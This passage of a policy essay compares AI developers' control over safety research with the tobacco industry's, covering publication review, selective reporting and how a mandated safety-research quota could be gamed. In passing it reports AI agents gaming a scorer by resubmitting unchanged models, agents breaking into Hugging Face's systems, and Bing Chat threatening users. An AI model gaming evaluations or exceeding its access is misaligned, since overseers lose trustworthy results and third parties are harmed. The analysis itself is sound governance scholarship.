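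The data are from 2020 or before and describe who received money, but they do not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded. They therefore show that a funding effect like the one found in medicine and tobacco could arise, not that it did. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, and they note that historians know what the cigarette companies intended only because lawsuits brought out the documents. They also point out that Google has itself argued that money can affect research. It questioned work that the Campaign for Accountability published against it because a rival, Oracle, funded the organisation.

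A company has a stronger hold over its own staff than over a professor with a grant, because a researcher who leaves loses access to the models as well as a salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 employees who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could match people at most kinds of work), only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving the staff to other teams as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left.

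Kokotajlo's count is one critic's estimate, and a researcher who moves to another developer may continue the same work. Outsiders can follow departures through public profiles and farewell messages, but they rarely learn which projects stopped when people left unless one of those people talks about them.

### Choice of topics

Strauss and colleagues made the widest count of what companies and universities publish about AI safety. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They weighted most of the counts by authorship, so a paper with two company authors out of four counted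 as half a company paper.

The companies' safety work had increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. To measure how much research addressed the effects of models in use, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of the generative AI papers for words linked to eight risky areas, among them medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Across all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, such words appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. They found only six company papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion in more than five years, and none from either group on addiction or on users who form relationships with chatbots.

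These figures are weaker evidence against the companies than they first appear. Universities, which have no product to protect, covered the same areas only slightly more often, perhaps because they lacked the data. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% against 12%). A keyword search also misses papers that use other words.

The companies published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but in one of the eight areas, accuracy, they nearly matched them, with 24 papers against 28. This area covers errors in computer code and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Customers notice both and complain, so a company that fixes them has a better product to sell. On misinformation, which mostly harms people who are not customers, the companies published 8 papers and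 the universities 53. Companies would produce roughly this pattern if they simply studied the problems they would profit from solving, without anybody forbidding a topic.

Strauss and colleagues also criticise how companies write about risk. In its March 2025 report on misuse of its Claude models, Anthropic described people using them for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. Strauss and colleagues argue that reports like this concentrate on users with harmful intentions and leave out harm from ordinary commercial use. This focus resembles the emphasis on users in social media research. The comparison is only partly fair, since Anthropic was disclosing unflattering facts about its own product, and criminals do misuse these models.

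Other researchers can and should repeat a count like this from published papers, because the data end in March 2025 and Strauss and colleagues favour compulsory disclosure. But people outside the companies cannot count the projects that managers turned down, or those that staff never proposed because they expected a refusal.

### Approval to publish

Researchers at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish. Checking a paper for trade secrets is ordinary for any employer, but reviews that also protect the company's reputation are disputed.

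The best-documented case is Google's. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) reported that Google had begun a "sensitive topics" review that year. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The article quoted internal webpages, and three current employees told the reporters that the policy had begun in June.

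*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that the list of topics also included bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19 and systems that recommend content. Shortly before a study on such systems was published, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean they should "hide from the real challenges". Google declined to comment for the story.

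Reuters had internal documents and the accounts of eight current and former employees, so there is little doubt that the review existed. But the evidence concerns tone and emphasis, and Reuters did not report that Google had changed any data. Freddy Homburger's account of his hamster paper is similar. In both cases, a reader of the finished paper would see a reasonable description of a real result and would not know that someone other than the scientists had asked for that description.

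The dispute at OpenAI is more recent, and the evidence for it is thinner. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of a December 2025 report in WIRED magazine. Four people told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two members of its economic research team leaving. One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company. The quotation is attributed to a named person, but it is second-hand because WIRED's sources supplied the message.

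OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of the economic research team. Both accounts could be true, because a team can take on more subjects and still publish fewer pessimistic findings. To settle the matter, an outsider would need a list of the studies the team began and what happened to each. A count of published papers would not show whether a missing study was stopped or never thought of.

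In 2025 four Meta staff members gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on the safety of children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the staff members alleged that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using the headsets, because of what regulators might do. Meta replied that it would have made any such deletions to protect minors' privacy.

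Meta's explanation is plausible for names, ages and recordings, since American law restricts the collection of personal data from young children. It is less convincing for the alleged advice about regulators. If the staff members are right, that advice resembles American Tobacco's reason for avoiding animal research in 1965. The allegations are unproven, and they are hard to test because the same deletion could protect a child's privacy and remove the evidence that she was at risk.

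### Release of results

A developer can also withhold information about a failure after it happens. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI system for searching the web, which turned hostile toward some users and even threatened them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, write that Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them. The public learned of the failure because users had seen it, but other developers could not learn much about its causes.

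Before 2020, according to Casper and colleagues, developers commonly released the code, models and methods behind their most advanced systems. They have since become more selective. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publications fell across all developers between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be publishing less to protect its competitive position. Competition is an ordinary motive for secrecy and has nothing to do with hiding harm, but outsiders see the same behavior whether a company withholds a paper to protect an invention or to protect its reputation.

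If a company releases a result along with the model and the test, outsiders can check the result but not how many other tests the company ran. The reader who received 17 studies out of 100 had the same problem. Failures in front of customers are harder to withhold than failures in internal testing, so the public record probably contains too few of the problems that developers catch before release, including the ones they fixed and could take credit for.

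### The case for the tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues are concerned that companies demand governments wait for strong evidence before regulating, when those same companies control much of the evidence. They do not accuse AI developers of setting up a secret council. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased science and told the public that nobody yet knew enough to act.

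To make the point, they print three unlabelled quotations and invite the reader to guess their origin. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill and complained of its emphasis on "hypothetical risks". The passages sound alike, but whether a demand for evidence is reasonable depends on how much evidence there is. The doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report, whereas in 2024 the evidence for several of the worst dangers people fear from AI, such as a model escaping human control, consisted mainly of arguments and laboratory tests.

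This difference is close to Casper and colleagues' own point, so it does not refute them. They accept that the evidence is incomplete and argue that the first laws should make companies produce more of it, for example through rules on documentation and disclosure. Their argument therefore depends on how much relevant information developers hold back. If developers hold back a lot, a call to wait for the evidence amounts to a call to wait indefinitely, much as it did in 1954.

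Casper and colleagues also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article in which 17 researchers wrote that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. This failure to disclose fits the pattern that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in social media research. It is weak evidence of anything more, since the article also called for incident reporting and research on risks. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

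Birhane and colleagues, at Trinity College Dublin, the University of Edinburgh and other universities, compare the industries more systematically. They listed 27 ways in which companies can influence regulation, based partly on earlier work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. These include lobbying, hiring former officials and paying for research. They then found 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition.

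Birhane and colleagues make clear that the 249 does not measure how much influence AI companies have. Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers shared news about regulation, and everyone involved knew that these articles concerned industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The University of Edinburgh's public summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, differs from the paper in that it dates all 100 articles to those events. The two groups differ greatly, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the forum's articles and only 3% of the Reuters ones.

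Judging what counts as influence was also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and at first they recorded exactly the same methods for 21 of the 100 articles and no methods in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed or dropped the item. The study is useful as a catalogue of methods that reporters have described, and it shows that AI companies use many of the methods that cigarette companies used. But most large industries lobby and hire former officials, so using the same methods does not show that AI companies are hiding a harm.

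### Where the comparison breaks down

Abdalla and Abdalla use the comparison to provoke readers, and they call it imperfect. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which nobody could say of cigarettes. The harms of AI are also harder to trace to their cause. For example, showing that a recommendation system has damaged a democracy is much harder than counting deaths from lung cancer.

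Frontier developers also publish findings that reflect badly on their own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI released a technical report on how its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Philip Morris, by contrast, made DeNoble and Mele withdraw their paper on rats and nicotine, and it is hard to imagine the company publishing a similar report about cigarettes.

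This example carries less weight for two reasons. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in itself secret. An alarming report on AI can also advertise the product by showing how capable it is, whereas evidence that cigarettes caused cancer gave no one a reason to buy them. Still, OpenAI admitted responsibility for a serious failure, which was sure to bring attention from regulators, and a purely cynical company would probably have said less.

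Some developers also ask governments to regulate them. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and its chief executive had signed a public warning about extinction from AI three years earlier. The cigarette companies promised to cooperate with public health authorities, but they did not ask for laws against the dangers of smoking. However, according to Birhane and colleagues, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped form a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

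The most important difference from the tobacco industry is probably that safety has commercial value for AI developers. Hill and Knowlton told the cigarette makers to stop competing over health, but AI developers advertise the safety of their models. A business will not trust an assistant that invents figures or deletes its files, so developers make money by finding and fixing such faults. The cigarette companies had no comparable remedy because the smoke itself was harmful.

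This argument applies only to harms that customers suffer themselves, notice and can avoid by going elsewhere. A customer may enjoy a chatbot that flatters him, and he is not the one harmed if someone else uses the same model to write malware. The accuracy papers and the scarcity of papers on persuasion fit this distinction well. Developers are therefore probably fairly reliable sources on failures that annoy their customers, and less reliable on harms to other people or on features that keep customers coming back.

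### Do developers play risk down or up?

Casper and colleagues worry that the industry exaggerates doubt about risk. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe so that politicians will neglect the discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information that AI already causes. Kayser-Bril contrasts them with cigarette makers, who asked for more evidence of present harm.

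Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in developing more powerful language models, but none of the executives who signed paused. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He thinks the executives probably saw how well the story worked, and he does not think they met in secret to plan this.

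The timing fits his explanation, but it fits others too. Large language models improved quickly in early 2023, and people who feared them would have spoken up then whatever the European Union was doing. Strauss and colleagues also think that talk of existential risk draws research away from present harms, but they trace the idea to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it before companies sold chatbots. Some executives could have believed in existential risk long before the idea was useful to them, just as Little held his views on cancer before the council hired him.

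Hiscott describes another cynical reading. Leaders who stress that AI is dangerous and hard to control may be presenting themselves as the only people who can control it, which would encourage regulators to rely on their advice. A related suspicion is that big developers want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them.

The industry's message is not consistently alarming either. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, criticised both the people who promise a life of leisure and the "doomers", who have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Kayser-Bril himself mentions that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a trial in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. The most common justification that Birhane and colleagues found in their 100 news articles was that regulation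 stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of them. Because they were collecting justifications for industry influence and not warnings, this is weak evidence of how often executives talk of catastrophe, but it does suggest that companies still use the older argument against rules.

The explanations lead to different expectations about how companies behave when they are not making speeches:

| Why executives warn of catastrophe | What they would write to each other | Which rules they would support | What their companies would publish |
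| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They believe it | The same fears they express in public | Rules that constrain their own company, even at a cost | Bad findings about future models and about products on sale |
| They want attention off present harms | Little fear of catastrophe, much concern about pending laws | Rules for future models, but not for privacy, discrimination or copyright | Many studies of future dangers and few of current ones |
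| They want an advantage over rivals | Estimates of what a rule would cost competitors | Licences and fixed costs that small companies cannot afford | Findings that make competitors' models look dangerous |

A mixture of these motives would not be surprising. Outsiders can most easily check a company's position on a particular bill, because lobbying letters often become public. A law that applied only to the largest developers would be a good test, because support for it would be hard to explain as a wish to burden small rivals. A company that warned of catastrophe and then opposed every binding rule on catastrophic risk would look much less sincere.

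Counts of published papers are hard to interpret. Studies on deployed systems are scarce among the companies' papers, as the second row of the table would suggest, but they are nearly as scarce among the universities' papers. A list of the studies each company began, including those it never published, would be much better evidence, but no company is known to release one.

Private messages would be the strongest evidence, as they were in the tobacco case. Kayser-Bril's theory requires executives to be less frightened in private than on stage, the reverse of what the cigarette companies' files showed. Such messages usually come out through lawsuits or leaks. According to Strauss and colleagues, by early 2025 AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright suits, and the chatbot company Character.ai faced suits over teenagers who harmed themselves. The copyright cases will mostly produce documents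 about training data, while the Character.ai cases are more likely to reveal what the company's staff knew about a danger to its users, and when.

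## How a required share of safety research could be steered

If a law made a developer spend more on safety research, the developer would still control its models, its data and what its staff may publish, and it would still decide most of what the money bought.

### What developers must do now

No law or accord in force by December 2026 appears to set a safety share, meaning a minimum part of a developer's research money, staff or computing power that must go to safety research. Existing rules concern testing, reporting and outside checks. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share core requirements, and urged Congress to build a national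 law on them. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Developers are helping to write the next rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its blueprint the day after a White House executive order on AI, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill in the House. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft of its own. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the largest developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. The summary mentions no minimum amount of research. The bill would apply to a company only if it develops very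 large models and exceeds one of two yearly thresholds: $500 million in revenue from AI, or $1 billion in spending on AI research. To apply the spending threshold, regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research, which they would also need to do to enforce a required share of safety research.

Congress is unlikely to go much further soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours explains that even after the Democrats' large gains in November 2026, overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. It thinks whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting might get that many. A required share of safety research would cost the companies far more than either.

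### Proposals and pledges

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. It called for a voluntary change and included no procedure for checking what the companies counted toward that share.

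The most detailed plan for enforcing a share is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The group suggests that the government require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and, eventually, at least 25% for safety research. That would leave about 5% for making models more capable. The safety share would start at 5%, so that little harm would result if companies used all of it to improve capabilities instead.

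Others have proposed thresholds that would trigger a shift in resources. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would encourage companies to move resources towards safety research or new uses of AI only after automated AI research passed a risk threshold. In November 2026 a forum user, ptd, asked in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* for 25% of compute to go to safety once models reach a certain score on an index of general ability. The figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's construction cost that often goes to safety. The comparison is a reasonable way to show that 25% is not outlandish, but it doesn't show how AI companies should use that share.

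In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised its work 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The words "to date" matter because developers' computing power grows quickly. If a company's total doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much after four years, and 20% of the original amount would be 1.25% of the new total.

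Within a year, OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. There seems to be no audited figure for how much it received.

AI companies have weakened other voluntary promises. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. The institute campaigns on these risks and several of the reviewers share its fears, but they worked largely from published policies, which anyone can read. This record is a good argument for a legal requirement, although a law alone would not stop a company from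 steering the research.

### What counts as safety research

Suppose, with invented figures, that a law requires a developer to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Before the law, it used 5% for work that nearly everyone would call safety research. Its lawyers then look through the company's other work for projects that could also count.

| Work the developer already does | Share of computing power | Why it could count as safety | What else the company gains |
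| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studying whether models deceive people or resist control | 5% | It addresses some of the gravest risks | Little in the short term |
| Screening customers' requests for misuse | 4% | It prevents some crimes | Fewer scandals and lawsuits |
| Reducing false statements in answers | 3% | Wrong answers can hurt people | A more accurate product |
| Training models to follow instructions | 5% | A model that ignores instructions can be dangerous | A more useful product |
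| Testing new models before release | 3% | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities | A comparison with rivals' models |

The developer can now report 20% without changing what any chip does, and it can defend every entry. The Frank Statement's broad promise of research gave the cigarette companies similar freedom, and it easily covered Little's interest in heredity.

Counting people instead of chips would not avoid the problem. For the column Mint published in March 2026, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people working on safety full time, about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai tried to be generous by including people with general titles such as "member of technical staff" and outsiders who hunt for bugs for a reward. But public profiles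 are incomplete, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though none of them supplied a better number.

Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the real figure. This may be true, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests while answering harmless ones more helpfully is doing both safety and product work. At present the objection affects only Anthropic's reputation, but under a quota a company could use the same objection to comply without hiring anyone.

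Test scores do not reliably distinguish the two kinds of work either. *Safetywashing* (2024), a comparison of safety benchmarks (standardised tests) across dozens of models, found that many correlate highly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model for commercial reasons, see its safety scores rise, and credit its safety research. The tests can still be useful, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but the scores would probably have risen without the safety spending. To measure the effect of that spending, a regulator would have to compare models of equal general ability.

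In November 2026 several writers tried to separate safety research from capability work more strictly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would classify research as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. In the table above, the work on false statements and on following instructions would then count as capability work. Screening would go into a category of its own, and the developer could claim 8% at most. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to suit it. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather wrongly exclude some safety work than count capability work as safety research.

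A rule this strict would probably have excluded training models on human feedback, which came partly from safety researchers and helped to make chatbots usable. Under such a rule, a company with a quota to fill would have less reason to look for methods that make a model both safer and more useful. This overlap matters in Gan's mathematical model, in which a regulator divides a developer's computing power. In the simulations, committing to a fixed rule before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm unless the safety work also speeds up capability.

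The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these arguments by requiring companies to publish the code and results of any research they count. A company that counted capability research as safety research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The AI Futures Project admits that developers would keep their most valuable code out of published experiments, so the results might be less informative about their best models. It would therefore allow exceptions to the publication rule with auditors' approval.

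### Which questions the developer asks

A company that really spent 20% on safety research would still choose the topics, just as Little was free to spend the council's budget on cancer research unrelated to smoking. Bengio and colleagues list many subjects that deserve more work, including honesty, bias, the inner workings of models, defences against misuse, and robustness, which means behaving reliably in unfamiliar situations. They also note that some aspects of robustness improve as models get larger. A developer could spend its whole share on those aspects and still be working on a listed subject.

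Regulators have good reason to set the quota in computing power, which they can detect and measure. But some of the questions most awkward for AI companies take very little of it to study. After leaving OpenAI in early 2026, the research scientist Zoe Hitzig warned that the company was optimising its models for engagement over users' welfare. Researchers could test whether this harms users by giving two groups of volunteers more and less engaging versions of a chatbot, following them for a year, and comparing their sleep, friendships and mood. The study would need psychologists and the company's cooperation, but it would use almost no computing power beyond the chats themselves, so it would barely count towards the quota, while a large experiment on the model itself would count for a great deal. A quota in money would treat the two more fairly, though accountants could manipulate it more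 easily.

This would widen an existing gap, since Strauss and colleagues found hardly any company papers on persuasion and none on addiction. A developer would not have to forbid the chatbot study, because its managers could truthfully tell the psychologists that the safety budget consists of chip time.

### Who does the work

The developer could give the work to its own staff, who depend on it for their jobs and access to models. It could also donate computing power to safety non-profits, which the AI Futures Project's proposal would count towards the requirement. If the company chooses the recipients, it can favour groups whose interests already suit it, much as the cigarette companies' lawyers recommended Carl Seltzer because his publications were already useful.

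A newer option is to have AI agents do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was on its fellowship programme. The three chose ten faults that were already widely studied and that a model on sale might plausibly have, including deception, flattery, invented facts, social bias, and giving in to requests disguised to get around a model's rules.

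For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small, publicly available model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's methods and scores before trying again.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark, it is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's score, divided by the perfect score minus the untrained model's score. If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, with 1 as the maximum, the method has achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes the corresponding root. A method that made no improvement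 on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest one. They also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents improved the models on all ten faults. For each fault, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best method did better than the human one on all seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed a method. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150.

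These are useful results, and a developer with a quota could reasonably point to them. But people set the targets, so the agents worked only on faults that people had already named and could measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or rare fault has no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve, and that faults that appear only during days of independent work would be slow and expensive to study. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point did not raise their scores. This suggests that human direction adds little once someone has set the target, but it does not show that agents can choose the right target.

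The agents' methods also varied little. In the work on flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, as did 95% in the work on power seeking. A developer that ran a thousand studies this way would have far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code and confirmed cases of cheating, so the agents and some of their inspectors could share the same blind spots.

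Experiments this small would use little of a quota measured in computing power. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and at half an hour each the training would have taken about 800 chip-hours, not counting the agents' own computing or the scoring. A developer that had to devote 20% of the computing time on 100,000 such chips to safety research would use up 800 chip-hours in less than three minutes. To fill the quota, it would have to run much larger experiments or an enormous number of small ones.

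### Which results it reports

A company that meant to pick among its studies would also want an enormous number of small ones. In the earlier illustration, about 17 of every 100 honest studies were reassuring by chance, so 1,000 agent-run studies of the same kind would produce about 170 reassuring ones. The developer could send a regulator 50 of these, all genuine, and keep 120 in reserve.

Scientists such as DeNoble and Mele witnessed the cigarette companies' choices. If AI agents run an AI company's studies, fewer scientists will see the results that the company leaves out.

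If a company has to log every study, it can't choose which ones a regulator sees. A regulator who could see all 1,000 would find about 630 that pointed towards harm, and the 170 would no longer reassure her. The company has to log each study before it knows the result, or it could call an unwelcome one a practice run. In a similar system used by Chen and colleagues, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method before training, the system locked the text, and the result appeared beside it on a shared forum.

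Chen and colleagues' results also show that choosing the best score can mislead without any intent to deceive. Each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and they warn that its score is therefore biased upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would, on average, be about eight points too high. A developer that reported only its best method would exaggerate its progress by that much, even if it had measured every method properly.

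Some agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none was among the methods they reported. The low number is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

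A log covers only the computers that its keeper knows about. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore thinks auditors need to check both that the visible computing power went where the company claimed and that there is no hidden computing power. A log also wouldn't record research that nobody started, such as a study of chatbot users.

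### How it describes them

Regulators and the public will mostly read summaries. Chen and colleagues report that AI agents beat experienced safety researchers on every fault both groups worked on. They also report that the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, with no chance to test and revise it, while the agents could make many attempts and keep the best. Their title includes the qualifier "well-characterized". A press office could leave out that qualifier and the sentence about the eight hours without making the summary false.

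The size of the share could be the line in such a summary that helps the developer most. A developer that announced "a fifth of our computing power goes to safety" would be reporting the resources it had used but not what it had found, as the Tobacco Institute did in its 1970 advertisement. Readers might take the figure as evidence that the models are safe, although a company that had found serious dangers could truthfully report the same figure.

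Dean and Larsen propose a fuller disclosure every two weeks or so. It would state how the company divided its computing power, how it estimated this, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and the estimated error. It would also describe about 30 projects the company had classed as non-capability work, chosen at random, weighted by the computing power they used. The random choice matters most because it would prevent a company from showing only its most admirable projects. A random sample of everything the council paid for would soon have turned up a Special Project. Dean and Larsen also expect that companies could misclassify work without lying, because people interpret unclear cases in the way that helps them meet a target.

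Outside assessments also depend partly on these summaries. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index based their grades largely on public policies, research, news reports and companies' disclosures, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. A developer that describes its research well could therefore earn a better grade than one that does the same research but says little about it.

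### What compelled research could still achieve

A developer that steers all five choices may still produce research that works against its interests. McAllister testified that the Surgeon General's reports cited research the council had paid for, and the companies could hardly call those scientists anti-tobacco activists. A developer would likewise find it awkward to dismiss a test its own staff had designed. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so a regulator or a rival could use them on other models.

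A quota would also make it harder for a company to avoid learning about its products' harms. Fear of lawsuits kept American Tobacco away from animal experiments, but a required share would force developers to employ people who look for unwelcome results. If a 20% quota applied to staff, 2,200 of the 11,000 employees in Glass.ai's estimate would have to work on safety, about six times the number it found. Any of them could notice and record a problem, and later be asked about it under oath. Meta's own researchers, for example, produced its figures on what vulnerable teenagers saw on its platform.

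A rule that developers partly evade might still be much better than no rule. Suppose the imagined developer, which must raise safety research from 5% to 20% of its computing power, meets three-quarters of the increase by relabelling other work and does real research with the rest. Genuine safety research would still rise to 8.75%, a 75% increase.

The argument is weakest on how other people would react. The public would hear 20% when the true figure was 8.75%, and legislators who believed the larger figure might put off rules on testing or release. Gan's model gives an idea of how much could depend on this. In one scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and using more computing power for safety early on lowers it to 51%. Those figures rest on assumptions, including that computing power counted as safety work produces safety knowledge. Relabelled work would produce no more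 of it than before, so a government that relied on such a forecast would be accepting more risk than it realised.

The value of a required share of safety research depends on whether legislators treat it as an addition to other rules or a replacement for them. It also depends on how quickly unwelcome findings become public. DeNoble and Mele's nicotine research for Philip Morris did eventually become evidence against the company, but DeNoble testified in 1994, ten years after Philip Morris closed their laboratory.

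## Ways to separate the money from control of the research

Philip Morris could keep DeNoble and Mele's findings quiet for a decade because it paid the scientists, owned the laboratory and decided what they could publish. Since the council closed, companies, governments and universities have tried several ways to divide those powers. Each can be judged by who picks the topics, who reviews the applications, who owns the data, who may publish, and whether the payer can stop the funding.

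### Tobacco money after the council

In autumn 2000, two years after the council dissolved, Philip Morris started its External Research Program. The program's stated aim was to address the public health community's concerns about smoking. It funded about 470 proposals at 60 medical schools and spent about $200 million in eight years. The council took four decades to give away a similar sum, though its earlier dollars were worth more.

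On paper the programme resembled the council's grants-in-aid, with outside review and freedom to publish. But the company set the research topics and ran the programme from its own scientific affairs unit. The physician Norbert Hirschhorn analysed the plan in 2001 and found that its review panel had nearly the same structure as the one at the old Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2005, three of the six advisory board members had ties to the Center. After studying the first round of projects, he concluded in 2006 that the programme did more for the company's image than for critical research on smoking.

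In autumn 2007 Philip Morris decided to end the programme, and the public learned of it the following February. Grant holders had no say in the decision. A scientist who hopes to apply again has to bear in mind that the company can end the funding, even if nobody there mentions it.

Judge Kessler's 2006 ban on rebuilding the council also covers the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. It applies to their function as well as their form, so a company cannot revive one of these bodies under a new name. But the ban binds only the companies in the case, and Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States and separated from its American parent company in 2008, was not a defendant.

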